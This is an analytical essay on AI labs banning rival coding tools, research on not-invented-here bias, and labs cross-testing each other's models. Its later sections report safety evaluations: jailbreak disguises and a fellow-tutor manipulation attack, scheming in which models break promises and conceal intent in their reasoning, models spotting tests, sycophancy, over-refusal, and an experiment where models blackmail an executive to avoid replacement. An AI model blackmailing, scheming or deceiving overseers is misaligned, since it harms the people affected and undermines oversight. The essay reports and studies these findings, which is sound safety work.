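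The formula also assumes that an engineer saves the same proportion of time on every task. But a better agent may finish some jobs that a weaker one can't do at all, and an engineer who has only the weaker agent must do those jobs by hand or drop them. An average speed-up can hide a few large losses.

A lab could replace the invented numbers with real ones by assigning the two tools to tasks at random. In the main example, coding takes about 15% longer with the lab's own tool. METR's first trial would have been too small to detect this reliably, since its interval extended about 18 percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to ten points either side would take roughly 840 tasks, if they varied about as much as METR's. A company with thousands of engineers could collect that many in days.

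### What a lab might gain from a ban

The best argument for accepting lower output now is that the lab's own tool may improve if staff use it. Engineers who build AI models are demanding users, and the people who can fix the tool work for the same company. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg that a company that wins at coding this year gets "the raw data you need to win at model capability next year". If he is right, a lab that lets its staff use Claude Code all day gives up some of that data, even if Anthropic keeps its promise not to train on what customers send.

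In the example, suppose the lab uses only its house tool for a year, at a speed-up of 1.3 against the rival's 1.5. It completes about 7% less work than it would have with the rival's tool. If the house tool then reaches 1.6 while the rival's stays at 1.5, the lab completes about 3% more each year and recovers the loss in a little over two years. But the rival's tool will also improve during that time, and only the part of the house tool's improvement that the ban caused counts as a benefit of the ban.

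Sales of the improved tool could make up the difference sooner. Those sales probably matter more to Microsoft and Amazon, which sell coding tools to other companies, than the time their own engineers lose. But a lab can dogfood its own tool without banning rival tools completely. Engineers need to have used a rival tool such as Claude Code to say exactly where the house tool is worse. A lab could make the house tool the default and leave the rival's available for comparison, and Google and Amazon have both ended up with something like this.

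A ban that slows one lab's work on more capable models might please people who think AI is advancing too fast, but it mainly lets other labs get ahead, and they may be less careful. Even if every lab had a ban, safety teams would usually slow down too. If capabilities and safety work both took 7.7% longer, each new model would arrive later but with about the same amount of internal safety research behind it. People outside the labs, such as academics and regulators, would benefit because they would have more time to prepare and could use whichever tools they liked.

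### Whether safety teams lose more

How much a safety team loses from a ban on coding tools depends first on how much it codes. Researchers who build test environments write software most of the day, so they fall near the right-hand side of the table. Those who read transcripts or plan experiments lose less. Capability teams write a lot of code, but they also lose less because they spend time waiting for long training runs to finish. Nobody seems to have published figures for either group, so there is no good reason to assume that safety teams lose a larger share of their time.

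Safety teams may lose more than capability teams from the same slowdown, because safety tests often have to be finished before a model's release. Suppose a team has ten weeks to test a model and plans tests that would take all ten with the rival's tool. With the in-house tool from the main example, the same tests would take almost eleven weeks. If the company won't delay the release, the team has to drop some of them. A capability team in the same position can often put an unfinished improvement into the next model.

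Safety teams also use rival models for work that in-house tools can't do, such as comparing another lab's model with their own. The reported bans mostly concern coding tools, and the reports don't cover whether safety researchers can still query a rival's model through its API. A rule written to stop leaks could reasonably distinguish between requests. Even for safety work, the case for a restriction is much stronger when researchers ask Claude to grade conversations with an unreleased model than when they send it published test questions, because the conversations could reveal far more about their lab.

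Whether a ban affects safety researchers depends on which teams and materials it covers. Amazon's approval rule covered production code, so it probably didn't apply to most research software. Meta's strictest limits apply to a division that builds coding tools, and Microsoft withdrew Claude Code from a division that makes office and consumer products. ByteDance's rule is more likely to hinder safety researchers, because a team studying the company's own models may well need code or documents that ByteDance classifies as L4.

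Google's exceptions are the most relevant because Google DeepMind does a lot of safety research. The former employees who named teams using Claude Code didn't mention safety teams. Safety researchers there may have had the same access as their colleagues, but if they had to apply for it, a "business case" would be awkward to make for work whose main result might be a reason to delay a product. Small teams also have less bargaining power than the engineers whose reported threats to leave helped keep Claude available at DeepMind.

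The wider access that Google granted in September should help, provided the quotas don't favour product teams. A lab could make sure its safety researchers can use rival tools by writing an exception into its rule for any work that involves no secret material, so that they don't have to argue for access each time.

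## Not-invented-here: what the research found and whether it fits AI labs

Management researchers have studied not-invented-here, a bias that may be behind bans on rival tools, since at least 1967, when an MIT student wrote a master's thesis on it. Their findings conflict. In some studies, research groups lose touch with outsiders, while in others, managers pursue competitors' ideas and ignore those of their own colleagues.

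### What counts as not-invented-here

Not-invented-here is a negative attitude towards knowledge from outside one's own group that leads people to reject or underuse it even when using it would benefit them. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) counts knowledge as outside if it comes from another field of expertise, another part of the organisation, another organisation or another part of the world. The paper treats the rejection as an error, so turning down an outside idea for good reasons doesn't count as not-invented-here.

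Their main example is the VDMA, an association of more than 3,100 German engineering companies. It put six of its members' unsolved technical problems to outside experts and received nearly 20 proposals for each. Many of the proposals were feasible, but the members' developers insisted on working out their own solutions and adopted none. Cost alone is unlikely to explain why they rejected more than 100 proposals, although a feasible proposal can cost more to adopt than it saves.

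People also refuse outside technology for reasons unrelated to this attitude. It may not fit the existing system, or may be too expensive or too risky. An engineer who objects for one of these reasons would also reject a colleague's invention with the same faults.

Some companies can't make use of outside knowledge even when they want it. In 1990, the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Google may have some trouble of this kind. The Star reported that people at Google were more concerned about engineers who struggled to adopt AI coding at all than about those who preferred Claude Code. Lifting a ban on Claude wouldn't do much to help the struggling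 engineers.

A company may also refuse because of a contract. A lab that keeps Claude's answers out of its training data to comply with Anthropic's terms may think very highly of those answers.

### Fifty project groups in one laboratory

The best-known study of not-invented-here is *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980), by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen of MIT. It examined 50 project groups at one American corporation's research and development laboratory. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, Katz and Allen asked the laboratory's 345 professionals whom they had talked to about work. Seven department managers and two laboratory directors then rated the technical performance of the projects they knew, on a scale from 1 to 7.

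Katz and Allen sorted the groups by their members' average time on the project and put ten groups in each band.

| Average time on the project | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

They also fitted a curve to the ratings. If *X* is the average time on the project in years, the predicted rating is

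4.89 × *X*^0.27 × *e*^(−0.10*X*)

The middle factor grows with time, which Katz and Allen attributed to people learning to work together. The last factor shrinks with time, and they suggested that not-invented-here might be the cause. The predicted rating peaks at about 4.9 at 2.7 years (0.27/0.10) and falls to about 3.9 by eight years. The curve explains over 80% of the variation in the data they fitted it to, but they had first smoothed the ratings with a moving average. Smoothing removes much of the scatter, so the curve would predict an individual group's rating much less well.

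The engineers' age doesn't seem to explain the decline. Among the 30 groups whose members had averaged at least 2.5 years on the project, performance tended to be lower the longer members had been there, with a correlation of −0.39. Adjusting for age weakened the correlation only to −0.28. Age had almost no relationship with performance once Katz and Allen adjusted for time on the project.

Long-standing groups also talked less to professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32), as the theory of not-invented-here predicts. Their members talked less to each other as well, though Katz and Allen had expected these groups to become more close-knit.

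The evidence is weaker for the theory's claim that isolation causes poor performance. If losing touch with outside experts caused the decline, adjusting for that contact should make most of the decline disappear. In the 12 development groups, this adjustment hardly changed the correlation between time on the project and performance, which went from −0.39 to −0.42. The correlation weakened to −0.20 when Katz and Allen adjusted instead for contact with the company's other divisions, such as marketing and manufacturing. In the 12 technical service groups, contact with outside professionals again explained little, and contact within the group explained much more. The six research groups were too few for this analysis.

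The groups became more isolated from outside experts, but most of the decline in their performance seems to have had other causes. The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline to less communication within the groups as well as with important outside sources. Katz and Allen also never measured anyone's attitude or recorded a group turning down an outside idea, so people may have stopped talking to outsiders for another reason, such as being busy.

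### Measuring the attitude directly

Later researchers asked people about their attitudes, and some tried to explain why people reject outside ideas. In a 2015 review that Hannen and colleagues summarise, David Antons and Frank Piller described five functions this attitude can serve. It can protect a person's self-image, as when an engineer rejects a foreign company's technology, or the standing of a group, as when a carmaker's combustion-engine specialists dismiss electric motors. It can express a person's values, as when an environmentalist rejects an idea that involves toxic materials. It can also spare people information that contradicts their beliefs, or bring practical rewards, such as credit for having thought of something themselves.

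Some of these are not clearly mistakes. The environmentalist may have a good objection, and an employee who wants credit may be sensibly pursuing their own interests, even if it costs the employer money.

Researchers have measured how common the not-invented-here attitude is and what it correlates with. A survey of 331 Danish manufacturers found that those where it was stronger made less use of outside ideas, though training staff weakened the link. At a large chemical company, employees in units with a culture open to outside innovation averaged 2.42 on a seven-point scale of the attitude, compared with 3.7 in units with a closed culture. Because people may not admit to the attitude, or even know they have it, *Assessing the not‐invented‐here syndrome* (Antons, Declerck and colleagues, 2017) presents an implicit measure as well as an explicit one. Implicit tests typically infer an attitude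 from how quickly people pair words, so they don't depend on honest answers.

Hannen and colleagues surveyed people about 565 research and development projects, each with an outside partner. Respondents who viewed the partner's information one standard deviation more negatively (about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale) reported using it about 6% less. Projects that used the information less also tended to be less successful.

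The survey can't distinguish prejudice from fair judgement, which is a serious weakness. It measured not-invented-here by asking people to rate their partner's information on scales such as relevant to irrelevant and trustworthy to untrustworthy. Someone whose partner had supplied irrelevant and untrustworthy information would score as highly biased, make little use of that information, and probably have a worse project. The respondents were also unusually open to outsiders, since all had submitted solutions to other organisations' problems through an online intermediary. Only about a tenth viewed their partner's information negatively, but the attitude may be more common elsewhere.

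Hannen and colleagues interviewed 32 research and development professionals and identified 13 remedies that companies already used. All 32 mentioned more contact between the people involved, and 27 mentioned a more open climate for innovation. Five described controlling information, for example by not revealing at first where an idea came from. A lab could easily try this with coding tools by having engineers review code without knowing which company's model wrote it.

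The survey tested perspective taking, a remedy that companies hadn't widely adopted. It means trying to see the project as the partner does. Respondents who did this a lot used more of the partner's information, and their attitude made less difference to how much they used. According to the statistical model, someone one standard deviation above average in both negative attitude and perspective taking would use about as much outside information as the average respondent. But nobody was assigned to practise perspective taking, and a good partner probably makes it easier.

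### Managers who prefer outsiders' ideas

Other research found the opposite bias. Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, followed Fresh Choice, an American salad-buffet chain, before and after it bought a small competitor called Zoopa in 1997. While they were competitors, Fresh Choice admired Zoopa and copied its restaurant design, its staff training and some of its food. After the purchase, Fresh Choice's executives could learn anything they liked about Zoopa, but they lost interest and concentrated on cutting its costs. All three Zoopa general managers who had joined the company left within three months.

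Fresh Choice might have had nothing more to learn, so Menon and Pfeffer also studied a case where the idea started inside the company. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory began developing online document services about three years before outside companies did. Xerox executives called the project an "ugly baby" and eventually stopped funding it. When the startup Impresse offered something similar, Xerox sent two managers to investigate it as a possible partner or acquisition.

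Menon and Pfeffer gave two explanations. The first is status. Managers compete with their colleagues for promotion, so adopting a colleague's idea means admitting that a direct rival was right. Learning from another company requires no such admission and can look like vigilance. The second is scarcity. A competitor's work is harder to get, so it seems more special. People also usually see only the finished version of it, while they see the faults of their own company's work every day.

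In a test of the first explanation, 110 MBA students imagined running a hotel chain and divided bonuses between two managers with similar results. One manager had copied a service from another hotel in the chain, and the other had copied it from a competitor. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students gave the manager who learned from the competitor an average bonus of 57 and the other manager 42. They also rated the manager who learned from the competitor as more creative and competent. A competitor's methods are harder to find out, so some of the difference may have been a fair reward for effort.

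Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) found in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* that the more threatened people felt by a rival, the more they avoided the rival's knowledge if the rival worked at their own company, and the more they sought it if the rival worked at another. In one of the studies, participants first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the same title, this made them less defensive about colleagues' ideas but also less eager to learn from outsiders. That supports the threat explanation, because a general preference for new ideas wouldn't change in opposite directions.

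These findings are limited too. Menon and Pfeffer call their own work "exploratory and preliminary", and in the later surveys MBA students answered questions about their experiences and about imaginary situations. Fresh Choice may also have been partly right to change its opinion of Zoopa, since its president said Zoopa turned out to have high food costs and a lot of waste. By contrast, a 2016 study by Hussinger and Wastyn, which Hannen and colleagues cite, found that employees were especially likely to resist knowledge from competitors.

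The two lines of research may conflict less than they seem to, because learning from a rival is different from depending on one. Fresh Choice copied Zoopa's idea of serving roast chicken without having to buy the chicken from Zoopa. Similarly, a lab can study Claude Code and copy its best features while barring its own engineers from using it. The preference for outsiders' ideas would explain the copying, but the studies don't test whether people would rely on a competitor's product.

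Google's coding tools look like a case of internal rivalry. According to The Star, several divisions were promoting AI coding in different ways, and Gemini's coding abilities were spread across half a dozen products. Kathy Korevec, who ran one of those products before leaving for OpenAI, described "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways". She blamed the system rather than the people. Status competition between teams could produce that result, but so could poor coordination in a very large company.

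### A test for company bans

None of this research can show that bias caused a particular company's ban. A ban can come from lawyers, security staff and accountants who have no prejudice against outside technology, and executives can overrule employees who do, so even a perfect survey of a lab's engineers would be weak evidence of why its management adopted a rule. AI labs also have to decide whether to send their work to a competitor, or to use a tool whose supplier forbids them to compete with it. The people in these studies didn't face that decision.

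But the research does suggest what evidence to look for. One can ask three questions about a refusal:

1. Does it continue after a fair comparison shows that the outside tool is better?
2. Does it continue once the company can use the tool securely and without breaking a contract?
3. Does it continue when the people who refuse also bear the cost?

The comparison should include the price and any benefit from having staff improve the company's own tool, since a lab may reasonably accept a worse tool for a while. The question about cost separates bias from self-interest. An executive who runs an in-house tool gains users from a ban, while engineers in other divisions lose time. If that executive would drop the ban once their own budget had to cover the lost time, the problem was incentives rather than bias. If all three answers are yes, not-invented-here becomes a likely explanation.

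### Google, Meta and Alibaba

Of the three companies' bans, Google's looks most like not-invented-here, although the evidence is mixed. Google hasn't published a comparison of Claude with its own tools, but it had indirect evidence that Claude was useful. Some of its engineers preferred Claude Code, and it let teams at DeepMind use Claude. Some employees on other high-priority projects also had permission to use Claude before the policy changed in September, according to IT之家's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Giving Claude to people on such important projects suggests that Google thought it was useful.

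Google didn't accept that it was behind. In April, Willison (2026) quoted a programmer who claimed that Google's engineers had become mediocre without realising it. The programmer argued that an industry-wide hiring freeze meant no one was arriving from other companies to tell them. This is close to Katz and Allen's theory that groups decline when they get no new members. Someone replying on Google's behalf said that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. That shows they were using AI, but the tools listed in the reply were Google's own, so it isn't evidence that the engineers knew how those tools compared with Claude Code.

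Google probably could have made Claude secure enough to use sooner, since it already sold Claude to its cloud customers. The contractual obstacle is harder to judge from outside, because Google would have needed Anthropic's permission to use Claude in building Gemini. The ban lasted more than a year if the email telling engineers to use only Google's models dates from June 2025. That is a long time, but a slow negotiation or a shortage of capacity could explain part of it.

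Much of the burden fell on engineers who had no say in the restriction. Google considered their use of AI in performance reviews but kept most of them from using a tool that some of them thought was better. IT之家 reports that the pressure to become more efficient with AI added to their frustration. By spring, Google's leaders were also anxious about losing the market for coding tools, so they had begun to feel some of the burden too. When the leaders opened Claude to all engineers in September, they described outside models as a supplement for specialised uses and kept Gemini as the main one.

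A refusal that ends when its disadvantages grow too large looks more like commercial strategy than a fixed attitude. Amazon's restrictions also ended. Antigravity fits the not-invented-here theory poorly too, because Google released it after paying $2.4 billion for talent and technology from Windsurf, so it was willing to pay for outside technology that it could control.

Not-invented-here is a poor explanation for Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex. According to The Next Web, Meta wanted its engineers to keep using the two tools, only more carefully, because it needed the best tools to move fast. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta would relax the limits if its suppliers gave permission. Mann reports in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that Meta was also trying to wean itself off expensive outside tools. Using them less saves Meta money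 but reduces its output if its own tools are worse, so Meta, at least as a company, has a good reason to compare the tools accurately.

The later fall in Claude Code use across Meta is harder to explain by contractual restrictions, because most of those employees presumably weren't building models. Cost and Meta's wish to have staff improve its own tools are more likely reasons. Bias could have contributed too, but Meta asked Google for more Gemini capacity than Google could supply, so it doesn't seem to have a general aversion to rivals' models.

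Alibaba banned Claude Code after the discovery of hidden tracking code in the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* reports that the company put it on a list of high-risk software after an evaluation. Alibaba's employees had evidently been using Claude Code before the ban, even though Anthropic didn't want them as customers, so they must have thought it was worth using.

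The question about security and contracts can't currently be answered for Alibaba. Anthropic could remove the tracking code and let an independent expert check, but its ban on Chinese-owned companies would still apply. It is also unclear how much output Alibaba loses by switching to its own tool, Qoder, or who inside the company bears that loss. Resentment of Anthropic may have played a part, but resenting one supplier after a public quarrel is different from disliking outside technology in general.

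### When engineers want the outside tool

In the classic cases of not-invented-here, managers or outsiders offer a technology and engineers reject it. For example, the VDMA's members had asked for help, and their own developers rejected it. At Google and Amazon, by contrast, engineers asked for Claude and management refused.

Managers may still be biased. Hannen and colleagues describe how a not-invented-here attitude can affect an organisation at every stage, from an engineer who never notices a new technology to executives who block its adoption because they fear losing influence. But the best-known remedies, such as rotating staff between teams or training engineers to appreciate outside ideas, would achieve little in a company where the engineers already want the outside tool and any bias is among managers.

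The engineers could also be the ones who are biased. Claude was scarce at Google, and the company's most prestigious AI lab had access to it. Menon and Pfeffer would expect people to overvalue something under those conditions. Engineers who used Gemini every day knew its faults well and may have known Claude mostly by reputation. This bias is less plausible for the DeepMind teams that had used Claude Code for months, because they had had time to discover its faults too. Their preference is better evidence than the opinion of someone who has never used it, although METR's finding that programmers misjudged how much AI sped them up applies to both.

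A blind comparison would help with either bias. The lab could give both tools the same tasks, remove anything that identifies the source from the results, and have engineers judge them. It would also need to measure how long people take to finish real work, since a tool can write good code and still be slow or irritating to use.

### Safety methods from rival labs

Published safety methods are a better test of not-invented-here than coding tools, because security concerns and contracts restrict their use much less. A lab can usually run a rival's published safety test on its own computers without sending the rival anything. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, for instance, is open-source. A lab that ignored a good free test would have fewer good reasons for doing so than a lab that bans Claude Code.

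Labs do use each other's tests, at least for measuring abilities and reliability. Anthropic reports Claude's scores on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI adapted from an academic test with its creators' help and released in 2024. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024 to measure hallucination. Policy ideas have spread too. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models' abilities were. OpenAI had a comparable framework by the end of that year, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

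These examples are evidence that labs don't reject all of their rivals' work, but they are weaker evidence about safety research. A good score on a well-known coding test helps to sell a model, so a lab has a commercial reason to report it whoever wrote the test. The safety frameworks appeared while governments were pressing all the labs for commitments. Better evidence would come from tests that are likely to embarrass the lab that runs them, such as tests for deception. One could use system cards to compare how soon labs adopt such tests from rivals with how soon they adopt equally good ones from universities. If labs took longer to adopt the rivals' tests, that would suggest bias against rivals.

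Even then, a lab might have good reasons to prefer its own tests. Attacks that OpenAI's red-teamers developed against OpenAI's models may miss Claude's weak points. A published test can also leak into training data, after which a good score means little. And a lab that has used one test for years may want to keep it to compare new models with old ones.

Menon and colleagues found that people pursued an outside rival's knowledge more when the rival threatened them, which suggests another reason why a rival's safety work might get too little attention. A rival's better coding agent threatens a lab's sales within weeks, so the lab's managers will want to know how the rival built it. A better method for detecting deception rarely takes customers from competitors, so they may feel no urgency about learning it. This neglect wouldn't be a case of not-invented-here, since the lab might neglect its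 own safety researchers' methods for the same reason.

Managers at an AI lab might take a warning more seriously from a rival lab than from their own staff. A safety team that finds a serious fault in a new model is asking colleagues to delay a product, and those colleagues compete with it for staff, computing capacity and influence. Xerox's researchers were in a similar position. Other divisions saw their project as a threat and quietly ignored it, and executives became interested only when an outside company had the same idea. Case studies of a copier company and a restaurant chain are weak evidence that AI labs behave the same way, and a lab's managers could also dismiss a rival's warning as an attempt to slow them down. A published warning is harder to ignore quietly, though, because customers and regulators can read it too.

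## Testing a rival's model to check its safety claims

Most of what the public knows about a model's safety comes from the company that sells it. The lab picks the tests, runs them and describes the results in a system card, and even an honest lab can fool itself this way. After reading one of Anthropic's system cards, the blogger nostalgebraist wondered in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* whether a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake would have published much the same document. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had examined an early version of that model and advised against deploying it because it schemed so often. But Apollo didn't test the version that Anthropic released, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of whether that version schemed.

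### What counts as a check

Someone has checked a lab's safety claim if they used different methods from the lab, had different incentives, and could have found the claim false. A rival lab has different incentives, but whether its methods differ depends on how it tests the model.

A rival can repeat the lab's own test, which may expose wrong settings, a lucky result or dishonest reporting. To find faults that the lab's test doesn't detect, the rival has to run a new test. It can also red-team the model, changing its attacks in response to the model's answers until one works. Red-teaming is the best way to check a claim that a safeguard is hard to defeat, but it reveals little about how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

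A rival can learn more about a model's safety by running a different test than by repeating the lab's own. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault, and the lab's test would miss 80% of such faults. If the model passes, the chance of a fault falls only to about 17%. Repeating the test would produce another pass and leave the chance at 17%. If the rival instead runs a different test that would catch half of the faults the lab missed, a pass lowers the chance to about 9%.

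### What access a tester needs

| Level of access | What the tester gets | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | The model and safeguards that customers use | Published scores, and behaviour in new scenarios |
| Reduced safeguards | The model without some of its external filters | Whether the model itself refuses, and what it could do if the filters failed |
| Visible reasoning | The model's written reasoning as well as its answers | Whether a false answer looks like a mistake or a deception |
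| Internal data | Training records, test transcripts, the model's internal calculations or interviews with staff | How the lab trained the model, and how it behaved before release |

Repeating a published test or running a new one usually requires only the public API. Red-teamers often need reduced safeguards, but anyone testing whether a model's filters work has to leave them on. Most suppliers' terms require red-teamers to get permission in either case.

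The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for much deeper access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign it must generally have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The access they give may include chains of thought (the model's written reasoning), activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) and the version with the fewest safety measures. A competitor would hardly count as independent, and few labs would want to give one this access, because activations and complete reasoning would be very useful to anyone trying to copy the model.

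### The exchange of August 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their tests on each other's models on 27 August 2025. OpenAI had tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic had tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT. Both labs had already improved on these models by the time the results came out. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August, too late for the tests, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* points out that Anthropic had also released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1.

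Claude did best on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its developer's instructions before a user's. In the simpler of two tests of keeping a secret, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations where the user tried to talk the model out of its instructions, the Claude models slightly outperformed o3. OpenAI had expected the Claude models to have an advantage because its red-teamers had written the conversations to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models.

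Claude did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and had an automatic grader score the answers for harm. Claude was most vulnerable to the very simple trick of asking how people did something harmful in the past. But when OpenAI's researchers read a large sample of the errors, they concluded that most of Claude's apparent disadvantage came from the grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. The score covered only the most harmful tenth of the answers, which would magnify such mistakes. If a model answered all 1,200 questions safely and the grader wrongly gave 30 answers the worst possible mark, those 30 would make up a quarter of the worst 120, and the model would score 0.75 instead of 1.

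In another test, the models played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning. The most effective attack, a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, worked on all but one of the models.

The hallucination tests revealed the biggest difference between the two labs' models. Asked short factual questions about music and entertainment without web access, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 81% and Opus 4 declined 62%. When they did answer, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the models knew when they were uncertain. Yet across all topics, the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers as o3, which nearly always answered. If the Claude models had mainly declined questions they would have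 got wrong, the answers they did give should have been right more often than o3's, unless o3 knew more.

OpenAI tested for scheming, meaning deceptive pursuit of a goal, in 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo. In one, the model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then had good reason to break the promise. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. Average scheming rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse. OpenAI could also read the models' reasoning, in which o3 usually wrote openly that it was going to lie, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid such language while doing much the same thing. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this difference,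 which matters because labs monitor reasoning to catch deception.

Anthropic concentrated on misuse, sycophancy and sabotage. It used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations and ran 50 longer automated investigations of each model. According to a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. All the models were sometimes sycophantic, even endorsing users' delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, usually after some initial resistance. o3 wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, mainly because they were generally better at long tasks.

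### What the exchange added

Some of the results repeated what the labs had already published. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini had reported results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o3 answered 49% correctly and 51% wrongly, and o4-mini answered 20% correctly and 79% wrongly, so both models rarely admitted ignorance. Anthropic had disclosed in May that Opus 4 would resort to blackmail in a test.

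OpenAI's most useful addition was probably its measurement of how often Claude declined to answer factual questions, since Anthropic doesn't seem to have published comparable figures. The weakness to questions about the past may also have been new to readers of Anthropic's documents. For its part, Anthropic measured sycophancy in OpenAI's models before OpenAI first published its own sycophancy tests, with GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, so they surprised OpenAI less than they did the public. But it credited Anthropic with testing unusual situations, such as whistleblowing and spiritual conversations, that OpenAI's own tests didn't emphasise.

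The exchange also confirmed some claims. OpenAI had found in its own tests that o3 was robust, and Anthropic, using different methods, rated o3 as better aligned than Opus 4 in most respects. Anthropic's result is stronger evidence than another good score from OpenAI would be.

Both labs admitted serious limits in their tests. OpenAI had developed nearly all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, so the comparisons between labs were rough. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they may have behaved better as a result. Anthropic used Claude to score the transcripts, which could have favoured Claude. It also tested OpenAI's models in a text format that didn't follow OpenAI's advice for using them. Some of its tests required writing the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API doesn't let outsiders do. Anthropic's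 team wrote that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

*OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing* reports that Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access that summer, but that Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, still hoped the cooperation would continue.

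### No published repeat

The two labs don't seem to have published a second exchange, though they came close to agreeing on one. The Information first reported the talks in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of the article, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. Each would have given the other API access to its commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed.

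Even if the companies had signed the agreement, it would have covered only models that customers could already use, so a rival could have checked the claims in a system card only after the decision to release the model. The agreement might still have been useful because it would have put the testers' rights in a contract, which is more reliable than goodwill between two companies that were also arguing over terms of service.

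In mid-September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). This work could include testing each other's models, but it could equally consist of meetings about policy.

### Sixteen models in one test

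A lab can test its rivals' models without offering anything in return. Anthropic did so in June 2025, after finding that Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a supervisor to avoid being shut down. To find out whether only Claude behaved this way, it ran similar tests on 16 models from seven developers and published the results as *Agentic misalignment*.

The models played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. In the main blackmail test, Alex was instructed to serve American interests, then learned from the company's emails that it was about to be replaced by a system with different goals. The emails also revealed that the executive responsible was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario to make honest alternatives look hopeless, partly by implying that the rest of the board was unreachable. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. Anthropic ran the test 100 times per model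 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to help classify the results.

| Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4: 96%; Sonnet 3.6: 87%; Sonnet 3.5: 86%; Sonnet 4: 79%; Sonnet 3.7: 65%; Opus 3: 51%; Haiku 3.5: 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 96%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 80%; GPT-4.5 Preview: 67%; GPT-4o: 15% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta: 80% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 79% |
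| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B: 9% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 0% |

Models from the same lab differed as much as models from different labs, so the results are of little use for ranking developers. A small addition to the prompt also raised Llama's rate from zero to 12%. But the study did show that the problem wasn't limited to Claude, which Anthropic could not have learned by testing only its own models. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, none of the models misbehaved.

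Anthropic published its code, and outsiders then checked the test. *Prism*, a project that automates research on evaluations, found that small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to blackmail indirectly, for example by asking an ally to do it. Anthropic's scoring missed these cases because it counted blackmail only when the model mentioned the secret in an email to the victim. *From 8B to Frontier* extended the test to 22 models from nine developers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have largely fixed the problem in their latest models. However, those models are very good at recognising tests and may have learned to recognise this one.

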